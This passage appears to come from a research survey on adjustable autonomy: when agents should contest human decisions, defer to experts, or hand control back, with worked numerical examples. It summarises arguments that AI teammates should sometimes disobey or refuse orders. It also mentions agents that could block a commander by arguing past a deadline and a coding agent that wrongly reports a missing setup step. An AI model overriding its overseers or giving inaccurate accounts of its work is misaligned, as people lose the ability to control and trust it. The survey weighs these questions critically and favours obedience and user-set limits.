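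The advantage for long discussions is hard to reconcile with the model. In three of the five settings, a discussion had less than an even chance of ending within 8.7 seconds, and in one the chance was about 5 percent. Agents that couldn't break off should have carried out the commander's decision immediately, and their results should have matched those of agents that always accepted it. The paper reports a statistically significant difference even in the least favourable setting, but doesn't make clear whether the difference is from always accepting or from always rejecting.

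The 2009 tests give a clearer reason to start long discussions, because the agents could stop them. In one condition, being able to stop a discussion saved an average of 3.2 more of the ten buildings at risk.

In the 2009 paper, RIAACT could also do worse than always accepting the commander's decision when raising a disagreement helped with a probability of only 0.3. Being able to break off a discussion doesn't prevent this loss, because it can come from discussions that end in time. In an invented example, accepting a disputed decision saves 7.5 buildings. Objecting saves 10 if the objection is useful and 6 if it isn't, because the commander then gives up a good plan. Objecting therefore saves 8.0 buildings on average if the probability that it is useful is 0.5, but only 7.2 if the probability is 0.3. The agents should object only if the probability is above 0.375.

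### Who judges that a decision is wrong

In RIAACT, the agents dispute a commander's decision when they expect it to reduce the team's average reward substantially. If they don't have enough information to tell, the decision counts as agreed. When the agents make the decision, the commander judges it, and no third party checks either side's judgement.

How often an objection is useful depends on the commander as well as the agents. Suppose the agents object to 90 percent of the commander's bad decisions and, by mistake, to 20 percent of the good ones. If 20 percent of the decisions are bad, 53 percent of the objections are useful. With a better commander, whose decisions are bad only 10 percent of the time, 33 percent of the objections are useful. With the limit of 0.375 from the last example, the same agents should object to the first commander but not to the second. Agents that helped a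 trainee could therefore hinder an expert, even if their judgement had not changed.

The agents may also object because they have a different aim. If a commander lets two warehouses burn to protect a school, agents that count buildings will register a net loss of one building. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, different kinds of disagreement need different responses. A dispute about facts calls for more information, a dispute about competing plans calls for deliberation, and a dispute about conflicting interests may call for negotiation. People can also rank values differently without anyone being wrong. RIAACT has a single action for all these cases and assumes that agreement improves the outcome.

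### Should an agent contest a human decision?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) offers an argument for letting agents disobey orders. It shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person really wants can always do better than one that follows the literal order. However, the robot's performance suffers if its model of the person is wrong, for example because it leaves out something the person cares about. The paper suggests that robots might decide intelligently when to obey but should err on the side of obedience.

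Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, went further and argued that AI teammates need to be able to disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step into the road and a car is coming. Before an agent overrides an order, it should consider its standing goals, work out what the person wants and how they plan to achieve it, and check whether the plan conflicts with those goals. If it does, the agent can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, refuse. RIAACT has a version of the conflict check but no step for working out the person's plan. With such a step, the agents might have realised that the commander was protecting a school.

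Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, pointed out that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal. This is a serious objection to a right of refusal, but a weaker one to RIAACT, whose agents can argue with the commander's decision but can't veto it, and must carry it out if they run out of time. Being able to break off a discussion therefore also protects the commander's authority, because otherwise agents that object too late could block a decision by talking past the deadline.

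Even so, an objection delays the decision. The model includes no loss from this delay if the team finishes before the deadline, but a real fire keeps growing. If 0.3 buildings were lost during each second of discussion, the agents in the table above should never start a discussion, because the expected gain is at most 2.5 / 9, or about 0.28 buildings a second.

### The missing human participants

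Schurr and colleagues used a simulated commander so they could run enough tests for statistically reliable results. They drew the length of each discussion from the same distribution they had used to compute the policy, so the agents had an accurate model of their commander. A real commander might take longer to answer each new objection, or give in just to end the argument. The tests therefore show how well the policy works when its assumptions about people are correct, but they do not check those assumptions.

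Other research has tested disagreement with real people, under less pressure. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups made predictions about risk. The groups made better decisions under some conditions. Unlike a devil's advocate, which objects because that is its role, an agent in RIAACT objects only when it expects a loss.

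Today's language models can raise objections in plain language, which the 2008 agents could not, but they don't always do so when it matters. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in small teams. In one group of tasks, a senior teammate became absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approached, and the model had to steer the team back in time. Five leading models succeeded in 67 to 94 percent of these tests. In another group, a teammate pressed for a larger share in a negotiation and threatened to leave, and the leading models reached the best deal for the team only 14 percent of the time. The difficult teammate was again simulated, this time with a script of fixed lines.

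*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is named for the result of its experiment with real participants. In one condition, each person deliberated with two language models over three turns, with up to 50 words per response. Reading the models' responses alone could take more than a minute at a normal speed, while the commander in DEFACTO had 8.7 seconds.

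## When availability and competence must be learned

The agents in the RIAACT tests had an accurate model of their simulated commander, but agents that work with real people have to start from guesses. Scerri and colleagues supplied rough estimates of how quickly and how well each party decided. An agent could instead learn each person's availability (how soon they tend to answer) and each party's competence (how well it decides).

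### The effect of a wrong reply rate

In the earlier case, the user's decision is worth 15, the agent's is worth 5, and the wait cost is 0.3 × e^(0.3t). The best hand-back time depends on the logarithm of the reply rate, so an agent that overestimates its user's reply rate by a factor of four will wait ln(4)/0.3 ≈ 4.6 minutes too long.

| True average time to reply | Agent's assumption | Agent takes control back after | Expected utility |
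|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 6.0 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 4.3 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 11.8 |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 10.8 |

Acting at once is worth 4.7, so the agent in the second row would do better not to ask. The opposite mistake, in the last row, loses only 1.0.

The agent can miss this error if it averages only the response times of the answers it receives. In the second row, the user answers only 40 percent of the questions before the agent takes control back, and those answers take 4.7 minutes on average, so the agent's assumption of five minutes looks correct. The agent also has to count the time it spent waiting for answers that never came. Over 100 questions, it waits about 807 minutes and gets about 40 answers, or one for every 20 minutes of waiting, which is the true average.

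Wang and colleagues tested how well their method for several agents sharing one busy person works when its estimates are wrong. In 144 artificial cases, they gave it incorrect probabilities and calculated its cost under the correct ones. With correct inputs, its cost averaged 0.10 percent above the lowest possible. When they understated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the average rose to 0.74 percent and the worst case to 10.3 percent. A simpler method, which planned each task as if no other task needed the person, did better under this error, averaging 0.53 percent with a worst case of 5.8 percent. This is probably because a method that rations the person's attention depends more on an accurate estimate of their availability.

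The average loss is small partly because large errors can have little effect on the plan. In one of their examples, an agent has asked a question, has no other work to do, and searches its records while it waits. If the person is free half the time, the agent should give up after five failed searches. We calculate that it should give up after seven if the person is free only a tenth of the time. Each failure makes the next search much less likely to succeed, so a fivefold error in availability changes the plan by only two searches.

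### Learning how much autonomy a situation allows

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns from people's reactions. The paper's examples use four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the agent asks for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest, it acts alone.

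The agent plans with an MDP that chooses an action and an autonomy level in every state. An *autonomy profile* lists the levels the agent may use in each situation, and the plan must stay within it. The agent records approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how likely each one is. As a simplified example, suppose that acting under supervision carries a penalty of 1, each override adds 5, and asking for approval carries a penalty of 2. Acting under supervision then has the lower expected penalty if the chance of an override is below 20 percent. A robot that has learned to expect overrides at 10 percent of blue doors and 40 percent of red ones should ask only at the red ones.

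Basich and colleagues proved that the agent eventually settles on the best level of autonomy for every situation if it keeps encountering all of them and the person's reactions are consistent and eventually stable. The person must also be willing to allow every level on the way to the best one. A supervisor who underrates a robot will hold it at a lower level than it could handle.

After 150 simulated runs of the same delivery and about 275 human reactions, a campus delivery robot was using the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still reach. At first it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. By the end it left 12.5 percent to a person and did the rest alone. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 runs and 375 reactions.

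The model keeps the cost of human involvement but leaves out reply delays, wait costs and coordination changes. Delay still affected how the researchers set up another test, in which a simulated car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car could ask for approval before it pulled out. Once it was in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait for an answer was unsafe, so the profile allowed only supervised driving or human control, which had the same effect as a very high wait cost.

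### People whose performance varies

An operator's performance can vary with things the system can't observe, such as fatigue or skill. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) presents a planning method that accounts for this when choosing, at each step, whether a human or an AI operator takes control. In a simulated task and a computer game, the method worked better than traditional formulations.

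Giving someone control can also reveal how well they are doing. Suppose an operator is equally likely to be alert, with a 95 percent chance of success at a task, or tired, with a 40 percent chance. The machine succeeds 70 percent of the time. The operator's overall chance is 67.5 percent, so the machine is the better choice for a single task. Over two tasks, the machine would average 1.40 successes. If the operator takes the first task and keeps control only after a success, the average rises to 1.43, because the first result is evidence of whether the operator is alert.

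*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to several robots that share one operator. According to Wang and colleagues, its bidding mechanism weighs the direct benefit of help against the chance to learn about the operator.

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, discussed earlier for its switching costs, also covers learning. An earlier version, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020), describes an MDP with two layers. The team member in control picks an action in the first layer, and the environment responds in the second. The algorithm estimates the two layers separately, so what it learns about the environment while one member is in control still applies when another takes over.

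For each unknown probability, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values that narrows as data comes in. It then plans as if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. Rarely tried options have wide ranges, which make them look attractive, so the algorithm tries them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues proved that *regret*, how much worse the algorithm does in total than the best switching policy, is very likely to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. If the number of steps quadruples, total regret roughly doubles and average regret per step roughly halves.

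The test used simulated drivers on a three-lane road. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated human could misjudge which lane was safest but coped better when there were many cars. The algorithm learned to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the human in heavy traffic. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm over 20,000 short drives with one team, and clearly better over 5,000 drives with ten teams that pooled what they had learned about the road.

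The simulated human took over instantly and drove the same way however often control changed hands. The researchers noted that real people often don't.

### Deferring now or one step later

Researchers who study *learning to defer* train software to pass some decisions to an expert. Most of this work treats each decision separately. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, considered treatments whose harm may appear only much later, so software that waits for a visible problem defers too late.

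At each step, their method compares a plan in which the machine chooses the current treatment with one in which the clinician does. Both plans then continue with the same mixture of machine and clinician decisions. Each deferral to the clinician carries a fixed penalty. The method works from existing records, which are compatible with many models of how patients respond, so it samples from these models. It defers if deferring now is better by more than the penalty in a large enough share of the sampled models. With a threshold of 60 percent, for example, it would defer if this held in 70 of 100 models.

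| Test | Value with machine alone | Value with expert alone | Value with the method | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination can beat the expert because neither party is better in every situation, but in the first HIV case the margin over the expert is within the uncertainty of the estimates. Looking ahead mattered most where treatments acted slowly. A version that considered only immediate rewards scored 36.8 on diabetes, almost as much as the full method, but only 9.7 and 4.6 on the HIV cases. No patients were treated using the method, and the diabetes "expert" was a computed policy.

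Control returns to the machine after each deferred step, so the method can produce a long series of transfers. But the clinician always acts immediately, as do the operators in Costen's and Balazadeh Meresht's models, so there is no reason to model wait costs or postpone a deadline.

### Late, missing and one-sided feedback

Wang and colleagues' model, from October 2026, restores some of what these models left out. It includes both an uncertain reply time and a cost for every period of delay, but no coordination changes. In one example, letting the agent withdraw a question after a successful search lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent, because the agent asks sooner when it can keep searching after asking. A low number of questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is using people's time well.

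However, the agents in this model don't learn. Wang and colleagues left that to future work, noting that a system that updated its estimates would have to balance improving them against acting on them. They also assumed that a person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, but people often sit down, answer several questions and leave. An agent that recognised such sessions could have its questions ready when one began.

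*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that does learn from late replies. A language model can answer a case itself or pass it to human experts with limited capacity. The system receives human feedback only on the cases it passes on, and only after a delay. The penalty for deferring also changes with the state of the system. For example, if one expert takes ten minutes per case, a case with five others ahead of it waits 50 minutes and adds ten minutes to the wait of every case behind it. Waiting is still penalized, but the agent's own earlier requests cause part of the wait. Late feedback makes this harder to manage. An agent that defers a case every five minutes and gets its first answer after an hour has sent another eleven cases before it knows whether the first was worth sending.

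Two related papers deal with experts who are not always available. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), availability and fees can change arbitrarily over time. When the agent defers, it learns whether the chosen expert was right, but nothing about the others. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the agent also sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it, but it can learn to correct the answer instead of adopting it, which resembles Cheng and Cohen's partial transfer of control. The agent knows who is available when it chooses, so it doesn't face the problem of a user who may never reply.

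A response can also come too late for the decision that prompted the question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a repeated game between an AI and a human overseer. In one version, a question from the AI changes the human's oversight only from the next round. The threshold for asking is then strictly higher than when the human responds within the same round, because the downside of asking is immediate and the benefit starts later.

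Robots can learn from refusals as well as silence. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot keeps an estimate of how likely a person is to help and divides the work accordingly. The estimate fell to 5 percent after two refusals in a row. After the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 percent.

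The robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) faces more uncertainty, since it can observe neither the operator's expertise nor whether help would be useful at that moment. The paper models this as a POMDP and lets the robot use trends in its own progress, such as getting stuck or recovering. The robot learns by *n-step temporal-difference learning*, in which the value of a request is estimated from the rewards over the next n steps plus the predicted value of the situation after those steps. Suppose a request carries a reward of −2, the next three steps each bring 1, and the robot then expects a further 5. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the request is worth −2 + 3 + 5 = 6. Looking several steps ahead suits this problem because the benefit of help often comes some time after the robot asks.

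Other recent models focus on taking control back. In *Flip-Team* (2026), a human and a machine share one cost over a fixed number of steps. The human always gets control if the machine agrees, but a human who tries to take over alone succeeds only with a certain probability. Control passes back to the machine only if both agree. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* uses similar rules. When human control has only a small advantage, the machine carries on. When the advantage is larger, the human may override the machine, and when it is larger still, both agree to a handover. An alert operator steps in early, while a tired or trusting one may leave the machine in charge for longer. Both models use the probability that a takeover fails in planning, but don't learn it.

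*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) also covers how closely to check the AI. In its main example, a coding agent fails to read a file because it uses the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it wrongly reports that a setup step is missing. After the first error, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more carefully or let it continue. The paper's model sets the work, the amount of checking and the rate of handovers in both directions over a period of time. Human control doesn't remove the risk, because the AI's suggestions still enter the work.

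By contrast, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the transfer final. A junior language-model agent decides at each step whether to continue or pass the problem to a senior agent. It learns to estimate its own chance of success from signals such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. Raw uncertainty isn't enough, because a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 10 for escalating, and the senior agent is right 95 percent of the time. At the final step, the junior should escalate if its own chance of being right is below 0.95 − 10/100 = 85 percent. At earlier steps, it can also continue to see whether the evidence improves. The fixed penalty for escalating includes the senior's delay, so there is no hand-back time to choose.

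### Does learning require mistakes?

An agent might have to wrongly cancel several important meetings before it learns not to, so learning could cause the errors that planning was meant to prevent.

This objection is weak for reply times, because an agent can learn them from harmless questions. After ten replies, its estimate of the reply rate will typically be within about a third of the true value. In the example at the start of this section, that puts the hand-back time within about a minute of the best one. The agent still needs separate estimates for different devices and kinds of decision, since how quickly someone replies about lunch may not predict well how quickly they will reply to a request to give a presentation.

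Rare, serious errors are much harder to learn about. An agent would need to make about 300 correct decisions in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it wrongly cancels fewer than one meeting in 100. That is three months of meetings for the whole Electric Elves group. The agent can gather this evidence without acting, by proposing an action and comparing it with the user's choice, as the early agents did with their dialogue boxes. But this takes the user's time and provides no evidence about cases in which the user doesn't answer.

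Basich and colleagues' reply was *gated exploration*, in which an agent must get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that its profile forbids. They also pointed out that all the feedback in their tests came from help the robot needed anyway. Still, the robot's expected costs rose in the early runs before they fell, and the safeguard depends on the judgement of the person who gives permission. A good record shouldn't remove the need for that permission. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that an agent's pursuit of greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

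Joshi and colleagues avoided live trials by learning from records of past treatment. Records can't show with certainty how a treatment that clinicians rarely used would have worked, which is one reason to sample many models. The method also estimates how much of the uncertainty more data could remove. In two sample cases, one from the artificial data and one from the diabetes simulator, the share was only about 1 percent, so further experiments on patients would have reduced the uncertainty very little.

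Too much caution can also prevent learning. In a simple test of the robot that tracked people's helpfulness, the researchers programmed the person to refuse the first request and accept the second. After the refusal, the robot's estimate of the person's helpfulness fell to 25 percent, and it took over every step except two, which it left with the person only because it couldn't do one of them itself. If it had been able to do everything, it might never have asked again and discovered that the person was willing.

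Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm guards against this by favouring options it has rarely tried. That is reasonable when trying an option only means asking a colleague one more question. In their driving test, the algorithm sometimes gave control to the worse driver in heavy traffic, and the only consequence of hitting another car was a penalty of 10.
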